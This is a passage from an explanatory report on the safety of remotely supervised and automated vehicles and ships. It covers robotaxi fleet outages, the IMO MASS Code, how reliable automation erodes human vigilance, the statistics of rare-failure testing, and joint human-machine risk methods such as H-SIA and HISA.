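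Six weeks earlier, on 18 May, Cruise had lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes. Staff could not see where the cars were, talk to the passengers, or access the system that let remote operators steer a stopped car to the side of the road. That system was the fallback for a stuck car, but it failed too because it used the same connection. Cruise disputed part of this account and said the cars had been able to move over by themselves.

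The companies that replied to Markey described a similar fallback. If a car cannot contact its remote staff in time, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over. This works for one car on a road with a free kerb. But when dozens of cars lose the link together, they need the same kerb space, and some may have lost the link in the middle of a junction while waiting for an answer about how to get out.

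A larger stoppage followed on 31 March 2026 in the Chinese city of Wuhan, where at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road. Some were on elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours, as Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune. The police blamed a "system failure", but Reuters (2026) reported the next day that investigators were still looking for the cause, which could have been a lost link, a software fault or something else. Whatever the cause, the fleet had no fallback that got its passengers out quickly.

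### The wrong answer

At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came upon a school bus that had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The law required traffic in both directions to wait. The car was the first vehicle in its direction to stop, and it sent a remote adviser the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The adviser answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

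Nobody was hurt. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, does not explain why the adviser gave that answer. Markey's office suggested that the adviser might have lacked an American driving licence or received old information over a slow connection. Neither seems especially likely, since the adviser was in Michigan and, because the bus was standing still, a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown much the same thing.

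Every company told Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject an instruction to drive into an obstacle it has detected. But it sends a question like this one because its software can't settle the matter confidently, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer. In Austin, the car had acted correctly on its own before a human's answer led it to do the wrong thing.

Designers could make this kind of mistake rarer by having the car keep waiting unless two advisers independently agreed that the bus had no active signals. That seems worth doing where children may be crossing, but it would double the work for each such request. Applying the same rule to dark traffic lights would double *h* in the load calculation and lengthen the queue in the next power cut.

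### A ship's master on land

A robotaxi can often stop and wait for advice, but a drifting ship cannot, so people in a shore control centre may have to take control of it rather than only give advice. They usually have more time to act than a driver would, but if they fail, help may be hours away.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has adopted its first code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, known as the MASS Code. It took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, the code aims for the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026), so it does not apply to a passenger ferry like *Estelle*.

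Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, goes through the provisions that concern remote operators. Under the code:

- A ship should always have one responsible human master. The master may work from a control centre on land, but should be on board if anyone else is.
- When command passes to another master, that person should have enough time and information to build situation awareness and get to know the ship and the centre.
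- Remote operators should be able to understand the system's outputs, check its decisions and override it. The override for navigation should be simple, immediately available and independent of the system it overrides.
- The data link should suit the operation, with attention to its delay, capacity and reliability.
- A centre that serves several ships should have separate staffing documents for each ship and a way to sort and delegate their alerts.
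- The systems should keep records for at least 30 days, in enough detail for investigators to reconstruct what the operators and the software did.

These provisions address the handover much more directly than a level of autonomy does. A master who takes command from another centre should not have to start in the middle of an emergency, as the captain of flight 447 did. The code also requires authorities to approve the control centre and the link as parts of the system, which Kasimatis counts among its main changes.

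The code's weakness is that words like "enough" and "suit" leave most of the difficult decisions to the country where the ship is registered. Kasimatis defends this approach because the code has to cover everything from decision aids on a crewed bridge to ships controlled entirely from land, and nobody has much experience with ships controlled that way. Leite Neves da Luz, a legal scholar, worries about a "capability gap", in which a master is responsible for a ship but lacks the information, time or means to control it. For example, the law of the sea requires a master to help people in danger, but a master on land can do that only if the ship carries rescue equipment that works without a crew.

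The IMO plans to bring a mandatory code into force in January 2032, after a period of collecting experience. Leite Neves da Luz argues that this period should include difficult tests, not just a count of voyages that end safely. He suggests testing transfers of command between centres, poor connections, overrides under time pressure, and alerts from several ships at once. The last test is the maritime equivalent of the San Francisco power cut, since one person may manage six ships comfortably until a storm or a satellite navigation failure affects four of them in the same hour.

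### Which failures distance removes, keeps and adds

Remote advice largely removes the need for a person to take over at speed, as long as the vehicle can stop somewhere safe and wait. Advisers also don't have to monitor a vehicle through long uneventful periods, because it contacts them when it needs help. If the invented fleet has 12 advisers on duty, each answers about 33 questions an hour on an ordinary day. This gives them plenty of practice with routine problems, but not with collisions or evacuations. Waymo's rate of serious crashes is low even counting any that its advisers' mistakes contributed to, so this division of work can evidently succeed.

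Remote supervisors gain much less from the move. They still lose concentration while watching a reliable machine for hours, and they still have to act quickly when something goes wrong, now with a delay and without the feel of the vehicle.

Silent failures can happen under every arrangement, and remote advice removes one defence against them, the safety driver in the car. Nothing would have prompted the software in Tempe to ask for advice, but a safety driver who looked up could still have braked. Waymo's advisers do not monitor the cars continuously, so they would learn of such a failure only afterwards. People can also still lose track of who has control. The crew of the *McCain* lost track of which of two neighbouring consoles had the steering, and when several control centres can command a ship, there are more places to check.

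Moving the operator to a remote control room adds delays, lost connections and a queue of cars waiting for the same operators. The queue is the hardest of these for a risk analyst to assess because it makes failures to respond depend on one another. With a driver in every car, those failures are usually mostly independent. But in a fleet that relies on one control room, a car is most likely to go without help when hundreds of others need it too. An analyst who multiplied the small failure rates of ordinary days would therefore wrongly conclude that a citywide stoppage was almost impossible.

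## Why is the risk hard to assess?

Multiplying failure rates as if they were independent can also mislead an analyst who studies one car and one driver. Suppose a supervised car crashes whenever it meets a situation it cannot handle and the driver fails to step in. Then

accident rate = *d* × *m*,

where *d* is how often such situations arise and *m* is the probability that the driver fails when one does. The formula is true by definition, but *m* depends on *d*.

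Suppose, using invented figures, that a car needs its driver to intervene once every 10,000 hours and the driver fails to do so 1 time in 100. That makes one accident per million hours. The manufacturer then improves the software, and the car needs intervention a tenth as often. A driver who has gone ten times as long without trouble may be much less attentive and fail 1 time in 5, which would make one accident per 500,000 hours, twice the original rate.

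| | Situations the car cannot handle | Share the driver misses | Accidents per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 1 in 10,000 hours | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| Better software, same driver | 1 in 100,000 hours | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| Better software, less attentive driver | 1 in 100,000 hours | 1 in 5 | 2 |
| Far better software, driver asleep | 1 in 10 million hours | All | 0.1 |

In the third row, the better car crashes twice as often as the original. Further improvement must eventually reduce crashes, because *m* cannot exceed 1. A car that needs help only once in 10 million hours is safer than the original even if its driver is always asleep. The most dangerous cars in this example are reliable enough that the driver stops paying attention, but they still sometimes need the driver's help.

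### Why the two numbers belong together

An analyst can't simply measure *d* by testing the software, measure *m* by testing drivers in a simulator, and multiply the two. *m* is an average over the situations the software leaves to the driver, and a new version of the software leaves different ones. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about any safety back-up, human or mechanical.

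Suppose the original car meets 100 difficult situations in a million hours. Ninety are easy for a person, such as faded lane lines, and the driver misses 1 in 1,000 of those. Ten are hard, such as a lorry stopped just beyond a bend, and the driver misses 1 in 10. That gives about 1.1 accidents. An update then lets the car handle all the easy situations itself. The car now needs help a tenth as often, but accidents fall only to 1.0, and *m*, the share of situations the driver misses, rises from about 1 in 92 to 1 in 10, even though the driver is no more likely than before to miss a hard one.

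Real drivers probably do change, and Zhao and colleagues expect better software to make them worse at intervening.

Records from road tests do not separate the two numbers either. Companies that test cars with safety drivers may have to report every "disengagement", in which control passes from the software to the driver. A disengagement happens only if the car or the driver detects a problem, so the number can fall because the software has improved or because drivers are noticing less. Some disengagements are also unnecessary, as when a nervous driver takes over from a car that was driving safely. If neither the car nor the driver detects a dangerous situation and it ends harmlessly, it is not recorded. Zhao and colleagues therefore reject the disengagement rate as a measure of safety, and warn that using it gives companies a reason to lower the number rather than make the car safer.

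### How much worse do people get?

There is decent evidence that people miss more failures when failures are rare. The flying-task experiment on complacency is one example. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire for measuring complacency, describes another experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the task by hand. The same thing happens without automation. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, the rarity of a target had a large effect on how often people missed it. According to the review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, people who work with systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of a failure.

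None of this establishes how steeply *m* rises. The twentyfold rise in the example was an assumption. Laboratory studies have to produce failures within a session of an hour or two, while a good car might go years between failures. Other studies compare automation with no automation, which does not measure the rise in *m*. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University study in which drivers using automation recognised hazards more slowly than drivers who were actively driving. They also overestimated how ready they were to respond, so asking drivers about their own *m* is unlikely to help.

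Experience in other industries suggests that the rise in *m* usually does not cancel the benefit. Feary and Roth, in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, draw on aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power, and say that automation has improved safety overall while adding new kinds of failure. However, airline pilots and reactor operators train regularly, and car owners don't. Assessors need to rule out the case in the third row of the table for a particular car, but they shouldn't expect every improvement to produce it.

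### Methods that take the system apart

Most quantitative risk methods assume that the parts of a system fail independently, so that analysts can study each part alone and combine the results. The white paper that IWASS prepared for its 2019 meeting calls this the "separation principle". The assumption lets analysts use proven methods, but it leaves out most of the interaction between hardware, software and people. For example, a faulty sensor can feed wrong data to the software, which can then show wrong information to the operator.

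The parts can also fail together because of something outside the system. Suppose a car's camera misses a pedestrian in 1 of every 1,000 encounters and the driver misses 1 in 100. If the failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100,000 encounters. But if all the camera's failures happen in low sun, when the driver misses 1 in 10, both miss the pedestrian once in 10,000. An analyst who measured both failure rates correctly but assumed they were independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of ten.

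Analysts also understand some parts better than others. Failure probabilities for engines and valves are well established. For software, analysts often estimate how many errors remain in the code, but that estimate is little help in predicting what the software will do when one of those errors is triggered.

For people, there is human reliability analysis, which grew up largely around trained crews following written procedures in nuclear plants. SPAR-H, a method that the American nuclear regulator published in 2005, shows how the sums work. An analyst starts with a probability of 0.01 that an operator misdiagnoses a situation, then multiplies it by factors for the conditions. Barely enough time multiplies it by 10 and high stress by 2. An analyst who treated an urgent takeover this way would get

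0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2,

or 1 in 5. This looks reasonable, but the starting value assumes somebody who is on duty and trained for the task. SPAR-H has eight factors, including training, procedures and the quality of the displays, but none for how long the automation has worked without a fault. The analyst could count that as a lack of recent experience, but the multiplier for experience was not designed with a driver watching a film in mind.

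Thieme and colleagues report that participants at the 2022 IWASS meeting had similar doubts. They thought that existing methods often do not account well enough for automation, and may suit simple, repetitive tasks of the kind that automation takes over. They also noted that the average behaviour of highly trained nuclear operators is easier to describe than that of car drivers, who differ in age, experience and nationality.

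When a system's level of autonomy can change, there is much more to analyse. If a ferry has four functions, and each can be under human control, machine control or both at once, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations and 81 × 80 = 6,480 possible changes from one combination to another. Most of these changes will never happen or will not matter, but analysts still have to identify the ones that do. Software that learns from data makes this harder because a small change in the scene can cause it to fail. The 2022 participants thought that working through all the scenarios might become almost impossible, and asked whether analysing a system scenario by scenario still made sense.

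### Credit for the driver

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems, formally takes the driver into account. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (how bad the likely accident would be), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the event would be dangerous) and controllability (how well the driver could prevent the harm). Together, the three ratings determine how rigorously the engineers must design the system, on a scale from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards that need only normal quality management fall below the scale.

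For a hazard that could kill and that could arise in everyday driving, the controllability rating has this effect:

| People able to avoid harm | Controllability rating | Required rigour |
|---|---|---|
| At least 99% | C1 | B |
| At least 90% | C2 | C |
| Fewer than 90% | C3 | D |

Limiting the size of a fault works well for a conventional engine controller. *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) gives an example in which the car's acceleration may not exceed the driver's request by more than 1.5 metres per second squared for longer than one second. A driver who feels a surge of that size can lift off the accelerator and brake, so engineers only have to keep the fault within the limit.

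Monkhouse finds three unstated assumptions behind such ratings. Engineers assume that the driver is always in control of the car and responsible for it, that the driver knows what is going on because driving requires it, and that a faulty system can simply switch itself off because the driver will carry on without it.

Shared control undermines all three. A lane-keeping system may be steering because the driver has drifted out of the lane. If it detects a fault and switches off, control passes to a driver who may not be paying attention. The ratings of older systems become doubtful, because engineers may have judged a loss of power steering controllable on the assumption that the driver was already steering. The definition of a hazard can also stop making sense, since nobody can measure acceleration beyond "what the driver has asked for" when the driver is giving no input. Monkhouse proposes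 goals that an observer could check from outside, such as keeping a safe distance from the car in front.

A controllability rating can also change the quantity it estimates. The rating is in effect a rough guess at *m*, usually made from engineers' experience before any customer has used the feature. It then helps determine how much effort goes into reducing faults, and therefore *d*. If a more reliable feature makes drivers less attentive, *m* changes and the guess no longer holds.

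Monkhouse's 2017 workshop brought together 41 specialists, mostly from suppliers and universities. They thought a hazard analysis would have to cover both the driver and the machine being in control, and the effects on other road users. Many also believed a car should not prompt people to take back control. One participant asked, "what does it mean for an autonomous system to fail?" The question matters because ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but software can follow its specification exactly and still misjudge a pedestrian. A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers these shortcomings, but it suggests using the same risk ratings.

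A cautious engineer could give the driver no credit and rate everything C3, which is sensible for a Level 4 car but less so for a Level 2 feature. D-grade engineering reduces faults, but it doesn't enable the car to detect things it was never designed to detect. The manufacturer relies on the driver to handle those, so somebody has to estimate how often the driver will fail.

### Counting failures that rarely happen

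Suppose an assessor wants to show that drivers miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 takeovers. If the true probability of a miss is *p*, the chance of seeing *n* takeovers without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The assessor needs enough takeovers to bring that chance down to 5 percent when *p* is 1 in 1,000:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

It takes about 3,000 faultless takeovers to support the claim with 95 percent confidence. As a rule of thumb, the number needed is 3 divided by the claimed probability of a miss. A single miss raises it to about 4,700. As Zhao and colleagues explain, 95 percent confidence means that a driver worse than claimed would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test. This is easy to misread as a 95 percent chance that the claim is true, which also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe beforehand.

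A good machine makes these takeovers hard to collect. The table gives the driving time needed for enough of them to occur naturally.

| Claim about misses | Faultless takeovers needed | Hours, at one per 10,000 hours | Hours, at one per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 10 | 29 | 290,000 | 2.9 million |
| Fewer than 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 million | 30 million |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 30 million | 300 million |

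Every improvement to the software therefore makes the driver harder to assess. A large manufacturer could collect thirty million hours of driving, since 82,000 cars driven for an hour a day would reach that total in a year. But it would also have to detect every situation in which the driver should have acted, including those that the software did not recognise and that ended without a crash, and even the crash reports have gaps.

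Judging safety from accidents instead takes even longer, especially if only fatal accidents count. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) cites a calculation that an automated car would have to drive 725,000 miles without a crash to establish, with 99 percent confidence, that it crashes less often than a human driver. For fatal crashes, the distance is 300 million miles.

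Industry practice requires much less evidence. Guidance associated with ISO 26262 treats a test in which 20 out of 20 drivers cope as a basic indication that a fault is controllable. By the same arithmetic, such a test shows that at least about 86 percent of drivers would cope. The test can reveal a bad design, but as many as 1 driver in 7 could still fail.

### What volunteers can show

Researchers can produce takeovers in a simulator or on a test track instead of waiting for them to occur. However, the people in these experiments differ from owners. They know they are in a study, they have usually just received instructions, and they are likely to face a takeover during the session. The test-track drivers who hit a stationary car or a bag had used the automation for only about half an hour.

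Being watched can make people more careful. In the visual-search experiment, participants missed somewhat fewer targets when a camera was recording them. The effect was small compared with that of target rarity, but it suggests that volunteers in a simulator may do better than owners alone in their cars. Other features of a simulator, such as an unfamiliar car and the lack of real danger, may make volunteers do worse. It is therefore hard to tell whether simulator studies overstate or understate the risk overall.

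Human-factors researchers therefore distinguish relative from absolute validity. An experiment has relative validity if it ranks conditions correctly, for instance by showing that drivers respond sooner to a sound than to a light. It has absolute validity if its numbers match those on the road. Simulators are probably good enough for many comparisons. An assessor estimating *m* needs absolute validity, and also more participants than a typical experiment has. If none of 30 volunteers misses a takeover, the true share of misses could still be nearly 10 percent.

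Telling people about a system's limits also has less effect than an assessor might expect. The Irish Times' *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars* (2024) quotes a researcher saying that some people trust the car even when the manual has names and pictures of the objects the car cannot detect. An assessor therefore cannot treat a clear manual as evidence that drivers will act on it.

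### Drivers and software that change

Owners also change their behaviour with experience, which researchers call behavioural adaptation. Ian Reagan and colleagues published a four-week field trial in 2021 in which drivers used a car that could steer itself within its lane. By the end, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, as they had been at the start. The trial was small, and it measured attention rather than how often drivers failed to take over when needed. Experience can also help, because owners may learn that their car struggles at a particular junction and take over early.

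A driver's *m* may even change from one week to the next. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of trust in driving automation, predicted that drivers would monitor more closely right after a failure, then gradually relax as the automation worked again. If that is right, an experiment with several failures in an hour mostly tests drivers who have just seen one.

The manufacturer also keeps updating the software. Zhao and colleagues point out that even if the software generally improves, an individual update may not improve it. A forecast based on the general trend cannot identify a bad update before failures begin.

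They also calculated how much old evidence counts after an update. In their example, the first version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. The assessor was already 90 percent confident, from the design and earlier tests, that the car would be about 100 times safer than the average American driver. Together, this belief and the miles driven are enough to claim with 95 percent confidence that the car's fatality rate is no higher than the average driver's. When a new version arrives, the assessor has to decide how likely it is to be at least as safe as the old one.

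| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A 1 percent doubt that the new version is at least as safe as the old one adds 19 million miles to the driving required. At 80 percent confidence, the new version needs more miles than the first one did. This happens because the calculation uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions about everything the assessor has not stated, and a belief that the new version is probably no worse than the old one is a weaker starting point than strong confidence in the design itself.

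The calculation concerns fatality rates in general, but risk is harder to assess when the car depends on its driver, because the assessor has to be confident that the car and driver together are no worse. In the example at the start, the new software was undoubtedly better, but the car and driver together had twice as many accidents.

A change in conditions raises a similar question even if the software stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. With 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure could replace only about 120 summer ones, though this is still much better than discarding the winter evidence. They leave software updates combined with changes in conditions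 to future work.

Manufacturers can also release a system in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", a proposal by Bishop and colleagues in which a company limits its early operations and expands them as safe driving accumulates. At each stage, the company needs confidence only about a limited period ahead. This seems a sensible way to contain risk, but if a driver supervises the car, each stage would have to last long enough for people to get used to the car, and a major update might mean going back a stage.

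### How much can assessors reuse?

Thieme and colleagues also record a more optimistic view from the 2022 meeting, that the foundations of risk assessment remain the same for autonomous systems and existing methods are a good place to start if analysts adapt them and acknowledge their limits. Some newer forms of human reliability analysis, which examine how people perceive and reason about a situation, should suit automation better than the older ones. The participants also pointed out that analysts often don't use data from similar systems. For example, the nuclear industry's long experience of people monitoring equipment from control rooms could help analysts who study remotely supervised vehicles.

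There is a fair case for keeping older methods of risk assessment. Asking what can go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow is as useful for a ferry as for a reactor. An analyst can also use an old method without trusting its exact numbers. If the accident rate is acceptable for any *m* between 1 in 100 and 1 in 5, the uncertainty about *m* does not matter much. If the rate is acceptable only when *m* is 1 in 100, the analyst has at least learned how much the design depends on the driver.

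The nuclear data should transfer best to shore control centres, where operators have training and procedures, read displays and respond to alarms, much as reactor operators do. An analyst would still have to adjust for differences, because a reactor crew watches one stationary plant, while a ship operator may watch six vessels in changing weather over an imperfect link. The data fit remote advisers to robotaxis less well, because these advisers answer short questions about unfamiliar scenes all day. For a private driver with a phone in hand, the data provide little beyond general lessons about time pressure and confusing displays.

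The nuclear industry's method of collecting data may be more useful than the data itself. Reactor crews train regularly in simulators, and the US regulator has worked with plants to record how they perform, so that analysts can replace some expert guesses with counts. Shipping companies and robotaxi operators could do the same with their control-room staff. Carmakers cannot easily bring customers in for regular tests of whether they still notice when the car makes a mistake.

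## How does concurrent task analysis trace failures between human and machine?

One way to adapt the older methods is to analyse the operator and the machine together. In a concurrent task analysis, the analyst lists the operator's tasks alongside the machine's and marks every point where one depends on the other for something, such as an alert, a picture or a command. If a task fails, the analyst can trace the consequences from the machine to the operator or from the operator to the machine.

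Concurrent task analysis is the middle step of Human-System Interaction in Autonomy, or H-SIA, which Marilia Ramos, Christoph Thieme, Ingrid Utne and Ali Mosleh developed for crewless ships with operators in a shore control centre. An earlier paper, *Collision avoidance on maritime autonomous surface ships*, covered the operators' tasks and the ways they could fail. *Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety* (2019) analysed the ship's tasks alongside the operators' tasks. *A generic approach to analysing failures in human–system interaction in autonomy* (2020) then added fault trees, which trace each failure to its causes.

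### One encounter in three steps

Both H-SIA papers use a ship collision as their case study. Here is a much simplified analysis of such a case, with invented details. A cargo ship with nobody on board is crossing a bay at night, and a fishing vessel is on course to collide with it in 12 minutes. An operator on land is responsible for the cargo ship but is not steering it.

The analyst first draws an **event sequence diagram**, which starts from one event and branches wherever a later event can succeed or fail. Here, the diagram starts with the two vessels on a collision course.

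| Event | Who | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Detects the fishing vessel | Ship | Go to B | Go to D, without an alert |
| B. Finds and carries out a safe manoeuvre | Ship | The vessels pass safely | Go to C |
| C. Alerts the operator | Ship | Go to D | Go to D, without an alert |
| D. Chooses a safe manoeuvre in time | Operator | Go to E | The collision course continues |
| E. Receives and carries out the command | Ship | The vessels pass safely | The collision course continues |

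Suppose the ship detects the fishing vessel, fails to resolve the conflict and alerts the operator, who then chooses a bad manoeuvre. The probability of this route is

P(A) × P(not B | A) × P(C | A, not B) × P(not D | A, not B, C),

where the vertical bar means "given that". An operator who has received an alert is more likely to succeed at D than one who has to notice the danger unprompted, so D needs a different probability on each route. The diagram reminds the analyst of that, but doesn't supply the numbers.

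In the second step, the **concurrent task analysis**, the analyst divides each event into the tasks that must go right for it to succeed and sorts them into three phases: taking in information, deciding and acting. Researchers originally used these phases to model how nuclear plant crews respond to accidents. The phases also suit software, which takes in data, selects an option and sends a command, so the analyst can describe the human and the machine at the same level of detail.

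| Phase | Ship | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Track the fishing vessel; receive commands | Notice the alert; read the chart and camera picture |
| Decision | Search for a safe manoeuvre; conclude that there is none | Judge the danger; choose a manoeuvre |
| Action | Send the alert and the vessel's track; carry out commands | Enter a command |

An analyst could go on dividing tasks forever, so the method has rules for when to stop. The B. John Garrick Institute for the Risk Sciences' *Concurrent Task Analysis for Autonomous Systems Safety* explains that the analyst must go far enough to show the three phases and to identify certain kinds of task:

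- An *interface task* gives something to another party or receives something from it. When the ship sends its alert, the operator has to notice it, so the analyst links those two tasks.
- A *parallel task* continues throughout and supports the others, as the ship's tracking does.
- A *trigger task* determines whether another task happens. If the ship never concludes that it has run out of manoeuvres, it never sends the alert.

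In the third step, the analyst turns these successes into failures and builds a **fault tree** for each event in the diagram. For event D, the top of the tree is "the operator does not choose a safe manoeuvre in time". Any of these would be enough to cause it:

- The operator gets no alert, because the ship did not send one, the data link failed or the operator was away from the desk, and does not notice the danger unprompted.
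- The operator gets wrong information, because the ship has tracked the fishing vessel wrongly or the display has a fault.
- The operator has the right information but misjudges it.
- The operator judges the situation correctly but takes too long.

The analyst stops at *basic events*, such as a failed data link, which the tree does not divide further. Engineers usually draw a fault tree for a particular machine, but Ramos and her co-authors made theirs generic, with basic events that apply to various designs and levels of autonomy. Its branches also cross from the operator to the ship, so the ship's software can be part of the explanation for the operator's failure.

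### A tracking fault that looks like a human error

Suppose the cargo ship's tracking software shows the fishing vessel crossing the ship's path to the right when it is actually crossing to the left. The ship makes a turn that should leave plenty of room, but the distance keeps shrinking, so the ship alerts the operator. An arrow on the operator's chart shows the fishing vessel moving right, and the camera shows only a few lights in the dark. The operator orders a left turn to pass behind the vessel, which sends the ship into its path.

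The fault tree traces the operator's choice of the wrong manoeuvre back to the tracking error, through the interface task in which the ship sends its track. An investigator who looked only at the last decision would record just the operator's wrong choice. The tracking error also caused the ship's own manoeuvre to fail, so it appears in two fault trees and has a large effect on the risk.

Call the tracking error *X*. Let *S* be any other reason why the ship fails to avoid the vessel, and *H* any other reason why the operator does. For simplicity, suppose that *X* always defeats both of them and that the alert and the data link always work. The collision course then continues if

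(*X* or *S*) and (*X* or *H*) = *X* or (*S* and *H*).

On the left, the operation seems to have two defences, and both must fail. The right-hand side shows that *X* alone can defeat both. Suppose *X* happens in 1 of every 1,000 such encounters, *S* in 1 of 100 and *H* in 1 of 20.

| Method | Encounters in which both defences fail |
|---|---|
| Analyse ship and operator separately, then multiply | About 6 in 10,000 |
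| Analyse them in one tree | About 15 in 10,000 |

As with the camera and the driver in low sun, multiplying the separate failure rates understates the risk, here by more than half. The tracking error came first in 10 of the 15 failures, but the operator's bad turn would be the most visible mistake in all 10.

The single tree also suggests a different remedy. Training operators to judge collision courses better would reduce *H* but not *X*, because these operators judged correctly from the chart in front of them. It would help more to give them a source that does not depend on the tracking software, such as the raw radar picture or the position the other vessel broadcasts. An operator who noticed that this source disagreed with the chart might then catch the error.

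### From ships to underwater robots and trucks

The ship case studies demonstrate the method more than they report discoveries about ships. In the first, Ramos and her co-authors showed that the analysis could identify tasks that depend on each other and show how a failure spreads between the ship and the shore. In the second, they showed that the fault trees could accommodate different designs and levels of autonomy and lead to specific failure events. That flexibility matters because a vessel may sail by itself in open water and under remote control near a port, and the analyst doesn't want to start a new analysis for each part of the voyage.

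*Human-System Concurrent Task Analysis* (2020) applies the middle step to remotely operated vehicles, the underwater robots that inspect installations on the seabed. Some of these robots can now do part of an inspection on their own while a person monitors them. The paper discusses how to turn the task analysis into operating procedures. The analysis lists who must do what, in which order and with what information, so it is already close to a procedure. According to the paper, the procedures should make operations safer for people and the environment, but this is a forecast rather than a measured result.

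The most detailed example is *Deriving human-system safety metrics for heavy-duty automated vehicle applications* (Cosmin-Spanoche, Correa-Jullian and colleagues, 2024), which models a typical American lorry operation, based on the published plans of the companies Aurora, Kodiak and Torc. A trained driver takes the lorry to the motorway and switches on the automation, which can drive there in clear weather. Staff in an operations centre monitor several lorries at once. The lorry can normally handle its own emergencies inside its operational design domain, but a sudden storm or a map error can take it outside that domain while it is driving.

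In their event sequence for a lorry nearing the edge of its domain, the operation has several chances to avoid trouble:

1. The lorry detects the limit and sends a takeover request, or the driver notices the limit unprompted.
2. If the driver does not take over, the lorry tries to stop safely.
3. If the lorry leaves its domain, it should detect this and alert the driver and the operations centre. The driver may also notice independently.
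4. If neither of them has noticed, the centre may receive a notification and contact the driver.

The full diagram has 15 events before the takeover, which has its own diagram. Several of these events can fail together, because a driver who has fallen asleep can miss the request, the road signs, the second alert and the call from the centre. Only the lorry stopping itself is an independent defence. The analyst would have to enter "driver asleep" as the same basic event in several of the fault trees, as with the tracking error in the ship example.

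Failures can also spread from the lorry to the driver. The task analysis splits a driver-initiated takeover into a task for the driver and a task for the machine. The driver has to decide to take over and then do it, and the lorry has to register the driver's input and determine that the driver is in control. If the lorry does not register the input, the driver does not have control, despite making no error.

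Cosmin-Spanoche and colleagues use these links to choose what companies should measure during tests. Their list includes:

- the share of takeover attempts that succeed, counted separately for those the driver starts and those the lorry requests;
- the time from a takeover request to the driver's first manoeuvre, and how close the lorry then comes to a collision;
- the share of alerts that the driver does not act on;
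- how long drivers leave the automation off when they could use it, as a sign of distrust.

A company could collect most of these figures from its data logs before its first crash, which makes them more useful than accident counts for a new system. Like disengagement counts, though, they leave out dangers that neither the lorry nor the driver detects. The count of unanswered alerts also does not distinguish a driver who sensibly ignores a false alarm from one who misses a real one. Cosmin-Spanoche and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a driver has noticed an alert, and call this count a partial indicator.

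### Checking the conversation at a handover

H-SIA covers a whole scenario, while a related method, Human Interaction Safety Analysis (HISA), covers the exchange of signals in which a car and its driver agree on who drives. *Towards Safety Analysis of Interactions Between Human Users and Automated Driving Systems* (Warg, Ursing and colleagues, 2020) laid the foundations for HISA by combining psychologists' knowledge of drivers with the methods car engineers use for faults in electronics. *Human interaction safety analysis (HISA)*, a page from VALU3S, a European research project on testing automated systems, describes four steps in the method.

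In the first step, designers propose a protocol. In a hypothetical example, the car sounds an alert, and the driver has 10 seconds to press two buttons on the steering wheel. If the driver presses them in time, the car lights a green lamp and releases the controls. Otherwise, it pulls over.

In the second step, the analyst writes out the sequence of signals between driver and car and varies the time between signals. This can reveal cases the designers did not consider.

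| What happens | Who the driver thinks is driving | Who is driving |
|---|---|---|
| The driver presses after 6 seconds and the lamp lights | Driver | Driver |
| The driver never presses and the car pulls over | Car | Car |
| The driver presses after 9.9 seconds, but the car has begun to pull over before it registers the press | Driver | Car |
| The driver presses and the car lets go, but the lamp is broken | Car | Nobody |

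In the third step, the analyst works out what each failure could lead to and builds a fault tree of its causes, using a model of human behaviour for those that involve the driver. In the last case, the failure occurs only if the lamp is broken and the driver misses the other signs that the automation has disengaged, such as a change in the feel of the steering wheel.

The fourth step is to assess the risk and change the design if it is too high. For example, the designers might have the car keep driving until it detects that the driver is steering. The car would then not run off the road while the driver waited for a broken lamp to light. But if the sensor that detects steering failed, the car would never hand over control. An earlier paper, *Safe Transitions Between a Driver and an Automated Driving System*, calls this danger "stuck in transition". It analyses this alongside mode confusion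 and "unfair" transitions, and works out how dependable the buttons, lamps and sensors need to be if the driver makes one, two or more mistakes.

More engineers should check whether one driver mistake, alone or combined with one broken part, is enough to leave the car without a driver. They can do this even when they have no good estimate of how likely the mistake is, which is often the case.

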